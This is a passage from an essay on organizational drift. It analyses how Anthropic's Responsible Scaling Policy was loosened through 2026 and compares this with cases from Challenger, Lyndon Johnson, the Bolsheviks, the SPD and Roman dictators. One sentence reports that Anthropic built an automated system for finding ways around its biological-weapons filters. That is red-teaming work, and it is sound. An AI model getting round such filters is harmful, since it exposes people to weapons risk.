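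Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, in which case Anthropic will wait until it can match them. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and lower them if rivals were lax, but now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals are strict or far behind.

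Some of the smaller revisions made the policy stricter, and others made it looser. The table lists the main changes up to version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in early December 2026.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Exception for careless rivals; six months between routine tests instead of three | New threshold for models that can automate AI research |
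| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause pledge; strongest security becomes a recommendation | Regular risk reports, which also cover some unreleased models; published safety goals |
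| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular-clearance staff | Company must disclose when it redacts a public report |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests because it had found that a three-month schedule produced rushed work. It excluded insiders from the security standard because it thought the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the danger. Both explanations are plausible. But Anthropic made the first change after finishing a round of tests three days late, and the second shortly before it had to meet the security standard, which it first activated in May 2025.

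### Drift or honest correction

Drift is gradual movement away from a standard through steps that each look small. Critics see the history of the pledge as drift, and some of them start that history before 2023. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Ruben Bloom recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. After Anthropic did push the frontier, the RSP became the reason to trust it, and then Anthropic dropped the pledge in the RSP too. The evidence for the earlier promise is mostly private conversations, and Mowshowitz allows that Anthropic may never strictly have made it. But he had the same impression, and says people made major life decisions because of it.

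The 2023 pledge was public. When a critic complained that the RSP didn't say when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. He now says he was describing where the lines were, not claiming they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, prefers the new policy but thinks that he and many colleagues made the old one sound much more ironclad than it was, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement."

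Thomas also says that staff could widely see early discussion of something like the third version as early as January 2025, and that drafts close to it were even more widely visible for at least three months before its release. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the third version only shortly before its release, so the earlier discussion did not mean the change had been decided. Still, for about a year outsiders relied on a pledge that many insiders could see was being reconsidered.

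The other reading is that Anthropic found a mistake and corrected it openly. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the third version at first but came to see it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones.

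Some of the new, non-binding goals have also produced results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters nearly three months before its target date. Anthropic sets these goals and grades itself on them, so this is modest evidence against the idea that only a binding promise can make a company do safety work.

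The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Oliver Habryka, who says employees repeatedly told him the policy bound the company, calls the old version "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He and Mowshowitz object to a company gaining trust by making a promise and then facing no consequences for breaking it. Someone can share that objection and still accept every reason for the third version.

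The 2024 footnote is better evidence of drift than the third version is, because Anthropic announced the third version and explained it at length but made the 2024 change only in a footnote. The 2024 change also made the much larger one that followed within sixteen months easier to defend. Williams and Freund were less worried about losing the pledge partly because it had "always been conditional due to the escape clause." Karnofsky, who argued for dropping the pledge, likewise writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. That fairly describes the 2024 text, but in 2023 the only comparable exception was for an extreme emergency, and GovAI's own footnotes record that Anthropic later broadened it.

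Events in November 2026 support both readings. The third version's highest threshold concerns AI doubling the speed at which AI improves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic first warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, then told them on November 10 that it had met it, based on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

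Anthropic made this declaration nine days before it sold its shares. Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to admit such things once an admission no longer forced a pause. The declaration is the best evidence so far that he was right, though a company selling shares also has legal reasons not to hide important facts. But under the 2024 policy, a similar finding would have required stronger security, which Anthropic expected to include protection against theft by states. Karnofsky thought the company could not build such protection in time without a pause that might last years. Anthropic had removed the pledge less than nine months before it would probably have had to honor it.

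Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic takes an extended pause that significantly hurts the company. On November 30, Eadicicco reported a halt to Anthropic's general releases of new advanced models. This may qualify, depending on how long it lasts and what Anthropic does with the models internally in the meantime.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the best-known theory of organizational drift by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA that the rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

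NASA had known for years that hot gas was eroding the shuttle's seals. Engineers documented the damage openly, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster and come to regard the breach as normal. This can happen without anyone being wicked or reckless. The people who approved the Challenger launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe.

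*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) combines Vaughan's account with studies of Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. It describes four mechanisms and finds each in AI labs.

- Production pressure: schedules and competition make safety work look like an obstacle, until people who want to wait have to prove that going ahead is dangerous. AI labs face pressure both from one another and from the rivalry between the United States and China.
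- False assurance from prior success: people treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. When a lab releases a model and nothing goes badly wrong, it gains confidence in both the model and the tests, even if the tests missed something.
- Structural secrecy: warnings get lost between departments without anyone hiding them. A lab's safety researchers may know about a problem that never reaches the people deciding on a release.
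- Erosion of independent oversight: regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee. AI labs mostly write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

The burden of proof has shifted in the RSP. Under the 2024 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The 2026 threshold for automated research takes effect only when the company determines that a model has reached it. NASA similarly once required people to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 it required those who objected to show that it was unsafe.

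Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases explain how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Organizations that drift and then correct themselves rarely face a formal inquiry. The comparison with Anthropic is also imperfect, because NASA's managers slid away from their standards without quite noticing, while Anthropic rewrote its standards and published the changes. Because the changes were public, critics could object to them, as they did in February.

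A company can follow a weakened rule perfectly and report full compliance, which is why Barkett and colleagues doubt that adding more rules would help much. Now that no fixed threshold triggers a halt at Anthropic, Chris Painter of METR worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise slowly without any one moment setting off an alarm.

### Past investments and departing staff

People who have invested heavily in a course of action find it hard to give up, even when it is going badly. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to play executives dividing a research budget between two divisions of a company. Those who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it was doing poorly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who inherited the same bad choice gave it a little over $9 million.

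A lab's leaders are like the students who chose for themselves. They chose to join the race, and each compromise they make to stay in it makes it harder to conclude that joining was a mistake. If they stop, they have to accept that the earlier compromises achieved nothing. Escalation differs from normalization because people who escalate can see how much they are giving up. It is also hard to distinguish from good judgment, since a company that has spent years building expertise may have sound reasons to continue. Anthropic's treatment of the pledge doesn't fit this pattern neatly. The company dropped the pledge despite having staked a good deal of its reputation on it, though it has never given up its place at the frontier.

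A company's standards can also fall without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 researchers object to a compromise. Ten resign, and the lab replaces them with people who knew about the compromise when they applied and don't mind it. The share of objectors drops from 30 to 20 percent, so the next compromise meets less resistance. Fast growth has a similar effect even if nobody leaves, because most of the staff will have joined under the newer standard.

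Barkett and colleagues cite public resignations at several leading labs by safety researchers who thought their labs had put products first. These resignations show that some objectors leave, but outsiders would struggle to establish whether their absence changed a later decision. Other objectors stay and speak up, as Hubinger and Samuel Marks did in September. They can object only to what they know about, so the July revision that limited who sees Anthropic's full risk reports has some importance. Anthropic explained that some material was too sensitive to share with a fast-growing staff. Employees outside the group of 200 or more with full access now see a version with minimal redactions and have to trust that nothing decisive is missing.

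### Investors, computing contracts and rivals

When Anthropic promised in 2023 to keep its finances ready for a pause, it recognized that a company can make itself unable to stop. It has since taken on much larger obligations. By October 2026 its deals for computing power totaled more than three times all the money that, by Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, it had ever raised. To pay for them, it needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, which depends on customers preferring its models to its rivals'. Buying computing power to stay at the frontier therefore commits a lab to staying there.

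Under the share structure in the filing, the founders can outvote all other shareholders, so investors can't order Anthropic to speed up. But they can sell their shares, and a long pause would disappoint the new investors, who are counting on years of rapid growth. A falling share price would make it harder to raise money and would reduce the wealth of employees paid in stock. Anthropic put itself under this pressure when it went public in November.

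Money can also make stopping easier. With its current cash reserves, Anthropic could survive a pause that would have ruined it in 2023. Whether it is freer to stop now depends on how much of that money it has promised to suppliers and whether it could delay or resell the computing power it has ordered. A company that still wanted to keep a pause affordable could publish an estimate of how long it could go without releasing a new model.

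The pledge to stop may itself have helped bring in some of this money, and so helped fund the growth that made stopping so expensive. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says Anthropic used its commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, and thinks it plausible that the company also used them to attract investors who did. Thomas accepts that they played some role in recruitment but declines to discuss fundraising.

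A compromise at one company can lead its rivals to compromise too. GovAI worries that others will cite Anthropic's retreat when they weaken their own policies, though nobody has yet shown that a company did so for that reason. But Anthropic's new promises make it easier for lower standards to spread. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety only if all the competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. One careless company at the frontier would therefore release Anthropic from that promise. If several labs adopted the same condition, one lab's lapse would release all of them.

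Anthropic has separately promised to try to match any one competitor's better safeguard. That promise favors stronger safeguards instead, since it doesn't depend on every rival behaving well. Its effect is weaker, though, because Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up.

### Two experiments on small wrongs

Psychologists have also tested whether small wrongs lead individuals to larger ones. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues reported four studies in which people had repeated chances to cheat. In one, participants solved problems over three rounds and reported their own scores. For some, the payment for each problem rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. Others could earn money only in the last round, also at $2.50 a problem. Those whose pay rose gradually were roughly twice as likely to cheat in the last round. Welsh and colleagues found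 that they had become better at excusing themselves, and that prompting people to watch for mistakes weakened the effect.

In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett and colleagues looked to the brain to explain why small lies lead to larger ones. They asked 80 volunteers to advise an unseen partner on how much money a jar of pennies contained. In some rounds, a volunteer could earn more by exaggerating, at the partner's expense. These exaggerations started small and grew over the rounds. The researchers scanned 25 of the volunteers and found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to each successive lie. The more a person's response dropped, the more their next lie tended to grow. Lies that helped only the partner did not escalate.

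Neither paper includes a replication by an independent team. Welsh and colleagues repeated their result across four studies, which is reassuring, but they ran all four themselves. Twenty-five people is a small sample for linking brain activity to behavior. Some prominent findings about cheating have also failed to replicate. In 2018, for example, a project involving 25 laboratories could not reproduce the finding that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments.

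Even if both results hold up, they come from individuals lying alone, for small sums, within a few hours. Executives who revise a safety policy over three years have colleagues, lawyers and critics watching, and most of their revisions are not lies. The finding about self-interest is the most relevant to them. A lab's leaders say they compromise for everyone's benefit, but the compromises also make them richer and more powerful, and in Garrett's experiment dishonesty grew when people stood to gain from it themselves.

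### Measuring each step against the original

Drift is hard to stop partly because people compare each new standard with the last one. Suppose a company could score the strictness of its safety policy, starting at 100, and allowed each revision to cut the score by up to 10 percent of its current level. After *n* revisions of the maximum size, the score is

100 × 0.9ⁿ.

A standard that starts at 100 and loses 10 percent at each revision falls to 90, then 81, then about 73, and after eight revisions it is about 43. The company has lost more than half of its original standard without breaking its rule. The cuts also appear to get gentler, shrinking from 10 points in the first revision to less than 5 in the eighth.

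Now suppose the company measures every revision against the original 100 and allows a total cut of no more than 25 percent. The first two revisions pass, because they leave the score at 90 and 81. The third would take it to 72.9, which is 27.1 percent below the original, so the rule blocks it.

Anthropic keeps its records in the first way, promising to log how each version differs from the one before. Many of the entries look reasonable. It also keeps the old versions on its website, so anyone can compare the 2023 version with the 2026 one, but nobody at the company has to explain the total change.

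No real policy has a single score, and the original policy may have been wrong. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's was. If so, a rigid limit would have held the company to a bad rule. The limit could instead let a company go past it after publishing a comparison with its first version and persuading someone who has nothing to gain from the change. An honest correction should be able to pass that test, even if it takes longer than the company would like.

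## Whether reformers who compromised for power returned to their principles

People who compromise to win power often intend to stop once they have it. Walzer's candidate hopes to govern honestly after the ward boss gets him elected, and CA23 reads Anthropic's strategy as a race to the front followed by a pause. Such a compromise is easier to defend if the people who make it later revert, that is, return to their original principle once they have power or the reason they gave for compromising no longer applies.

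Politicians have been making this bargain for much longer than AI companies have. Five questions help in judging how it turned out:

1. What was the principle?
2. What did they give up, and why?
3. What power did they win or keep?
4. Did they return to the principle?
5. What made returning easy or hard?

Someone who first adopts a principle late in life may do a great deal of good with it, but his case is weak evidence about whether people who set a principle aside will return to it.

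### Lyndon Johnson and civil rights

Lyndon Johnson entered the House from Texas in 1937 and voted with the southern bloc against civil rights for the next twenty years. He opposed bills against lynching, job discrimination, and the poll taxes that kept many black and poor southerners from voting. When he ran for the Senate in 1948, he called President Truman's civil rights program "a farce and a sham." In his first Senate speech, he defended the filibuster, the unlimited debate that southern senators used to kill civil rights bills.

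Johnson's votes against civil rights helped him rise. Richard Russell of Georgia, who led the southern senators, backed him for Democratic whip in 1951, party leader in 1953 and majority leader in 1955. A Texan who supported civil rights in the 1940s would have lost Russell's help and probably his seat.

Historians disagree about how much Johnson believed in racial equality during those years. As a young man he taught poor Mexican American children in Cotulla, Texas, and he told Congress in 1965 that he had never forgotten them. In the 1930s he ran the Texas branch of a New Deal program for young people and quietly steered money to black students. But he used racist slurs in private for most of his life, and some of the evidence of his early sympathy comes from his own accounts, given after he had reason to emphasize it. His biographer Robert Caro thinks that Johnson's compassion was real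 but that he put his ambition first whenever the two conflicted. If Caro is right, Johnson had a principle to return to, although he had given up little for it.

Johnson returned to supporting civil rights gradually. In 1956 he did not sign the Southern Manifesto, in which about a hundred members of Congress attacked school desegregation, though its organizers did not press him to. The next year he steered the first civil rights act since 1875 through the Senate, which passed it 72 to 18. To avoid a filibuster, he let opponents remove a section that would have allowed the attorney general to sue over segregated schools and other violations. He also accepted jury trials for some officials who defied court orders on voting, and southern juries were usually all white. The act helped few people to vote. By then Johnson wanted to be president, and a politician known only as a defender of segregation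 had little hope of winning a national election.

After John F. Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, Johnson no longer needed Russell. Within days he asked Congress to pass Kennedy's civil rights bill. Southern senators held it up for more than two months, until the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end debate, the first time it had done so on a civil rights bill. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned segregation in restaurants and hotels, outlawed job discrimination, and gave the attorney general power to sue over segregated schools, which was part of what Johnson had bargained away in 1957. The Voting Rights Act followed in 1965. Within about three years, voter registration among eligible black people in Mississippi rose from roughly 7 percent to about 60 percent.

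Lyndon Johnson had much help in passing civil rights laws. The civil rights movement had made them harder to delay, and Republicans supplied 27 of the 71 votes that ended the filibuster of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The police attack on marchers in Selma, Alabama, in March 1965 then put voting rights at the top of the agenda, and the Voting Rights Act passed that year. As president, Johnson also answered to the whole country, including black voters in northern cities. Senator J. William Fulbright of Arkansas, known for liberal views on most other subjects, still answered only to his state's voters. He signed the Southern Manifesto and voted against both acts. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison suggests that Johnson returned to his principles in large part because of the office he had won.

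Lyndon Johnson's return to his principles did not undo his earlier votes against civil rights bills. His votes in the House had seldom changed the outcome, since the House passed several of the bills he opposed and southern senators then blocked them. When he moved to the Senate, he joined those senators in blocking bills. The later laws against segregation could not make up for the years black Texans had already lived under it.

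### Adolfo Suárez and Spanish democracy

Adolfo Suárez rose inside the dictatorship of Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain until his death in November 1975. Suárez governed a province, ran the state broadcaster, and then led the Movimiento Nacional, the regime's official political organization. When King Juan Carlos made him prime minister in July 1976, many people who wanted democracy despaired. The historian Ricardo de la Cierva wrote, "What a mistake, what an immense mistake!"

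In less than a year, Suárez had dismantled most of the regime. His Political Reform Law provided for a parliament elected by universal suffrage. He used Franco's own procedures to pass it, which meant that Franco's parliament had to vote for its own replacement. It did so in November 1976, by 425 votes to 59 with 13 abstentions, and about 94 percent of voters approved the law in a referendum the following month. In April 1977 Suárez legalized the Communist Party. Senior officers believed he had assured them he would not, and the navy minister resigned. Two months later, Spain held its first democratic election since 1936.

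Suárez showed little sign of being a democrat before the mid-1970s. He may have concluded, as other officials of his generation did, that the regime could not long survive Franco. He is better described as a convert, or as an ambitious man who saw that his future lay with democracy. His career shows that an insider can use power gained under a bad system to end that system, but it provides almost no evidence that someone who hides a principle to gain power will still hold it once in power. His conversion does seem to have been real in the end. When armed civil guards stormed parliament in February 1981 and fired into the ceiling, most deputies dropped to the floor, but Suárez stayed in his seat.

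He also had the support of the king, who wanted reform, and of Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, the president of Franco's parliament, who designed the law and a fast procedure for passing it. Strikes and protests made it risky to leave the regime as it was, and the European Community would not admit a dictatorship. Members of the old parliament could hope for a career in the new one.

Spain's amnesty law of October 1977 freed political prisoners but also prevented the prosecution of officials who had abused people under Franco. Spain's politicians may have been right to think that democracy depended on it, but the victims lost their chance to see those officials tried, and not all of them had agreed to give it up.

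### The Bolsheviks' temporary measures

The Bolsheviks, the revolutionary socialists who took power in Russia in 1917, had opposed the death penalty. Martov (1918), in *Down with the Death Penalty!*, recalled watching Lenin, Trotsky and other leaders vote against it at an international socialist congress in Copenhagen in 1910. When the Provisional Government restored it at the front in July 1917, the Bolsheviks protested its use even against traitors. The Second All-Russia Congress of Soviets' *Decree on Abolishment of Capital Punishment* (1917) ended it there again as soon as they had seized power.

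By Martov's account, Bolshevik forces began killing prisoners almost immediately after the abolition, and local security commissions later had hundreds of people shot without trial. In June 1918 a new revolutionary tribunal passed its first death sentence, on Captain Shchastny, who had saved the Baltic Fleet from capture. The judges heard Trotsky, who had ordered the arrest, but refused to let Shchastny call witnesses. He was executed ten hours after the sentence. Martov led the Mensheviks, a rival socialist party, and his pamphlet is a furious attack, so his larger claims about the number of dead need caution, but there is no doubt that the Bolsheviks changed their position.

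Whether they abandoned a sincere belief is less clear. Kushen (1993), in *The Death Penalty and the Crisis of Criminal Justice in Russia*, thinks that Lenin never deeply opposed the death penalty and voted as he did in Copenhagen out of expediency. Trotsky later recalled that when Lenin heard of the 1917 abolition, he asked how anyone could settle with their enemies after disarming. If Kushen is right, Lenin had no principle to return to, though the workers who had believed the party's promise could still complain that it had deceived them.

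The Bolsheviks kept calling the death penalty temporary. They abolished it in 1920, saying they had destroyed the most important secret counter-revolutionary groups, then restored it within four months. In his 1922 *Draft Preamble to the Criminal Code of the R.S.F.S.R*, Lenin proposed letting tribunals use it "pending the establishment of conditions guaranteeing Soviet power," and he lengthened the list of crimes punishable by death. The Russian Soviet republic's *First Soviet Criminal Code* (1922) allowed shooting "until abolition by the All-Russian Central Executive Committee." Kushen counts thirty-four capital offenses in the code.

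Soviet leaders abolished the death penalty again in 1947 and brought it back three years later. In the early 1960s they extended it to bribe-taking, counterfeiting and large-scale theft of state property. Kushen describes a continual search for new enemies. Under Lenin they were supporters of the old empire, under Stalin they were peasants who had grown richer, and under Khrushchev they were people who damaged the economy. A measure meant to last until the government feels safe can last as long as the government keeps finding threats, and here the people using the power also decided whether the danger had passed.

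The ban on factions began in a more obvious emergency. Bolsheviks had long argued in organized groups, each with its own platform. By March 1921, years of war had ruined the country, and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base were in revolt. That month, Lenin's *Preliminary Draft Resolution Of The Tenth Congress Of The R.C.P* proposed dissolving all such groups and expelling anyone who refused to comply. A clause that the party kept secret allowed a special meeting of senior officials to expel members of the Central Committee, the party's leadership, by a two-thirds vote. The congress included that clause in the text it adopted, *On Party Unity* (1921).

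Lenin told the congress that the party had never before let its Central Committee expel its own members. He called the power "an extreme measure" and hoped nobody would have to use it. He also opposed an amendment that would have stopped members from electing future congresses on the basis of rival platforms. He said the party might need such elections if it faced another question as serious as the 1918 peace with Germany, and that one congress could not bind the next. He apparently expected open contests to remain possible, but his resolution set no end date for the ban on factions and named nobody to review it.

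Opposition groups reappeared, and the party tolerated some of them for several years. Lenin fell ill in 1922 and died in 1924. In November 1927, Stalin's majority used the ban to justify expelling Trotsky and Zinoviev, another leading Bolshevik, from the party. Historians still argue about whether Lenin would have lifted the ban, but his intentions made little difference once other people controlled the party. The ban was also hard to repeal because members who wanted to repeal it would have had to organize, which it prohibited.

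### The German Social Democrats and Michels's iron law

By 1912, Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) was the largest party in the national parliament, with 110 of 397 seats. Two years later it had more than a million members, dozens of daily newspapers and a large paid staff. It had a lot to lose, and its older leaders remembered 1878 to 1890, when the government had outlawed its organizations and papers.

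The German Social Democratic Party opposed militarism and held that workers of different countries should not fight each other. As it grew, it became more careful about acting on its beliefs. In 1905 it endorsed the mass strike as a defensive weapon, but the next year it agreed not to call one without the trade unions, whose leaders feared for their members and funds. In 1913 its deputies voted for new taxes on wealth that would pay for a larger army, because they had long wanted the rich to pay more.

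In late July 1914, the SPD organized large demonstrations against war. On August 3, its deputies decided, 78 to 14, to approve war loans for the government. The next day they all voted in favor, and Hugo Haase, a party chairman who had opposed the decision, read out the statement defending it. Many deputies believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia, and many of their voters agreed. They also feared that the government would ban the party again. A few days earlier, two leaders had taken some of the party's money to Zurich for safekeeping.

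For some deputies, approving the war loans was not a betrayal. August Bebel, who had led the SPD for decades, had said he would take up a rifle in a war against Russia, so their opposition to war had always allowed an exception for defense. That exception proved very wide, because the government could persuade them that the war was defensive. Most SPD deputies kept approving war loans until 1918, though they joined a call for a negotiated peace in 1917. Those who refused lost their place in the parliamentary group and formed a rival party. The majority gained a share of power in October 1918, when Germany was close to defeat. Other parties had enough votes to pass the first loans without the SPD, so its refusal might not have stopped the war, but by approving them it gave up its chance to lead the opposition.

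The sociologist Robert Michels had already offered an explanation of the party's caution. In *Political Parties*, published in 1911 and based largely on the SPD, which he had left four years earlier, he argued that every large organization comes under the rule of a few people, a tendency he called the "iron law of oligarchy." A large membership can't decide everything together, so it chooses representatives and hires officials. The officials learn skills that ordinary members lack, and they control the money, the newspapers and the agenda. Most members are busy, and many are grateful to leave the work to someone else. Officials then become hard to replace. Their income and standing depend on the organization, so they start to protect it even at the expense of its original purpose.

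The 1914 vote, taken three years after Michels's book by the party he had studied most closely, seemed to confirm his theory. But critics have attacked both of its claims, that leaders become entrenched and that their aims become more conservative.

*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception to the claim about entrenchment. In the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, two internal parties regularly competed and voted each other out. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together, local branches had a good deal of independence, and defeated leaders could return to their trade without losing much income. The three sociologists thought such conditions were rare, so they treated entrenchment as a strong tendency that particular arrangements could resist, rather than as an iron law.

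Entrenched leaders don't always become cautious, either. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman studied local unions in California that had settled into routine and then took up aggressive organizing again. A crisis had usually brought in new leaders, some of whom had experience in other movements. National union officials had also pushed for change, sometimes restoring a purpose that local officials had neglected.

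Critics also say Michels used "oligarchy" too loosely, because delegating decisions to a few people is different from being unable to remove them. The SPD's leaders may have voted for war because their supporters wanted them to, in which case more democracy inside the party would not have helped. Michels later joined Italy's Fascist party, which is a reason to be wary of his political conclusions but doesn't refute what he observed about officials and their jobs.

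### Emergency powers with a deadline

The Roman Republic tried to solve the problem in advance. In a crisis, one of the two consuls, the chief elected officials, could name a dictator for a particular task, such as fighting a war or holding an election. The dictator outranked every other official but was supposed to step down when the task was done or after six months, whichever came first. The other officials kept their posts, the Senate kept some oversight, and the tribunes, who represented ordinary citizens, could intervene.

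Rome appointed dictators dozens of times before 201 BC, and none of them made himself a permanent ruler. According to the historian Livy, a dictator appointed in 363 BC to hammer a ceremonial nail into a temple wall tried to raise an army instead, and the tribunes forced him to resign. Livy wrote centuries later, and some of his stories are partly legend, but they agree with other evidence that the limit on the office generally held.

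The Romans then appointed no dictator for well over a century, until Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office in 82 BC after winning a civil war. A law passed under his control gave him the power to remake the constitution, approved the killings of his enemies, and set no end to his term. He resigned within about three years, after strengthening the Senate as he had wanted. But he had shown later generals that an army could win a dictatorship without the old limits.

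Julius Caesar first held the dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC. He became dictator again in 48 BC for about a year, in 46 BC for a ten-year term, and in early 44 BC for life. A group of senators murdered him weeks later. The ancient biographer Suetonius repeats a hostile report that Caesar thought Sulla had not known his ABCs when he gave up the dictatorship.

The six-month limit worked only while others could make a dictator leave. Sulla and Caesar commanded soldiers who looked to their generals, rather than to the Senate, for land and rewards, so nobody in Rome could enforce the limit against them.

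Modern governments also find emergency powers hard to give back. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency for forty years. Congress responded in 1976 with a law under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have kept renewing it. The law also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored this duty for decades. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has in practice needed enough votes to override a veto in order to end an emergency.

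France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. Before the emergency ended in 2017, parliament wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law with an expiry date, then made them permanent in 2021. In 2022, Hungary's government replaced its pandemic emergency with a new one that it justified by the war in Ukraine.

These examples are vivid, but many other emergencies ended with little notice, including most of those that democracies declared during the pandemic. The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Emergencies may not have caused all of that decline, because governments tend to declare them when a country is already in trouble, and a leader who means to weaken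 democracy may declare one as a pretext. The result still gives citizens good reason to ask for more than a leader's assurance that a measure is temporary.

### What the cases can support

| Case | Held the principle first? | End date | Who could push for a return? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Probably, but weakly | None | Civil rights movement, national voters, Congress | Returned |
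| Suárez | Little sign of it | None | King, opposition parties, voters | Converted |
| Bolsheviks, death penalty | Doubtful in Lenin's case | None | Nobody with power over the party | No lasting return |
| Bolsheviks, factions | Partly | None | Rival groups, until the party expelled them | No return |
| SPD | Yes, except in a defensive war | None | Dissenters, who were pushed out | No return during the war |
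| Early Roman dictators | Not a personal compromise | Six months | Senate, consuls, tribunes | Left office |
| Sulla and Caesar | Not a personal compromise | None for Sulla; Caesar's term kept growing | Nobody, short of violence | Sulla resigned; Caesar did not |

These are a few hand-picked cases with both kinds of ending, so counting them can't show how often people return to their principles. The cases historians remember are also a biased sample. Johnson is famous partly because he came back. If he had died of his heart attack in 1955, he would probably be remembered as a skillful segregationist, and nobody would count him among the people who meant to return and ran out of time. Politicians who never reached power are remembered even less. This bias makes returning look more common than it is. A smaller bias works the other way, because people who never return are easily dismissed as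 never having believed in anything.

Johnson is the table's only clear case of an individual returning to a principle he seems to have held, and his belief in it was weak. Someone who defends a compromise by promising to put it right once in power can cite him to show that this happens, but not that it is likely.

Deadlines helped when someone else could enforce them. Early Rome had a deadline and officials who could insist on it, while in France and the United States the people in power could extend theirs. The Bolsheviks had no deadline. Their conditions for ending the death penalty depended on their own judgment of how safe they were, which is the weakest kind of limit in any of these cases. A lab sets the same kind of limit when it says it will slow down once the race is less dangerous but decides for itself when that is.

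In both modern success stories, Johnson and Suárez faced outside pressure from allies and opponents who wanted the change and could make it hard to refuse. Among the Bolsheviks and in the SPD, the people most likely to demand a return to principle were inside the organization, and the leadership could expel them. A lab's troubled employees are in a similar position, since they can object or resign but can't outvote the people who run the company.

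New supporters can help or hinder a return to principles, depending on what they want. Johnson gained voters who cared about civil rights when he became president, while the SPD's growth gave it officials whose jobs depended on its survival. An organization that compromises to grow should look at who is joining and funding it. Anthropic's new shareholders, who want growth, are more like the SPD's officials than Johnson's new voters.

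Some compromises are also easier to reverse than others. Congress could replace the laws Johnson had defended, and Spain could vote to end Franco's institutions, although neither country could repair all the harm done in the meantime. The Bolsheviks could have abolished the death penalty again, but they couldn't have undone the executions they had already carried out. A lab can restore a safety pledge it has dropped, but it can't take back a technique its rivals have learned from it or recover the time lost to a faster race.

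## Whether scientists and companies turn back when their reason weakens

Politicians who compromise for power can usually find a reason to wait a little longer before they turn back. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American-led program to build the atomic bomb, had less room to do this. Many had said they joined mainly because they feared Germany would get a bomb first. That reason disappeared over a few months, and by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. One scientist left because of this, and almost everyone else kept working.

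### Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool when the war began, explains in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) why he started research on the bomb. He had persuaded himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using such a weapon only if they had one too and threatened to retaliate. He never imagined that they would drop it, even on Germany. Miller (2005) quotes this passage in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*. Rotblat also calls his old faith in deterrence a folly, since Hitler might well have used a bomb whatever the threat.

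Rotblat reached the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, early in 1944 and soon had doubts. The American effort was so large that he didn't see how Germany could match it while fighting a war. In March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat still stayed for most of the year. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he was very unhappy about the work but couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. He resigned once he learned that they had abandoned their project, and left on Christmas Eve.

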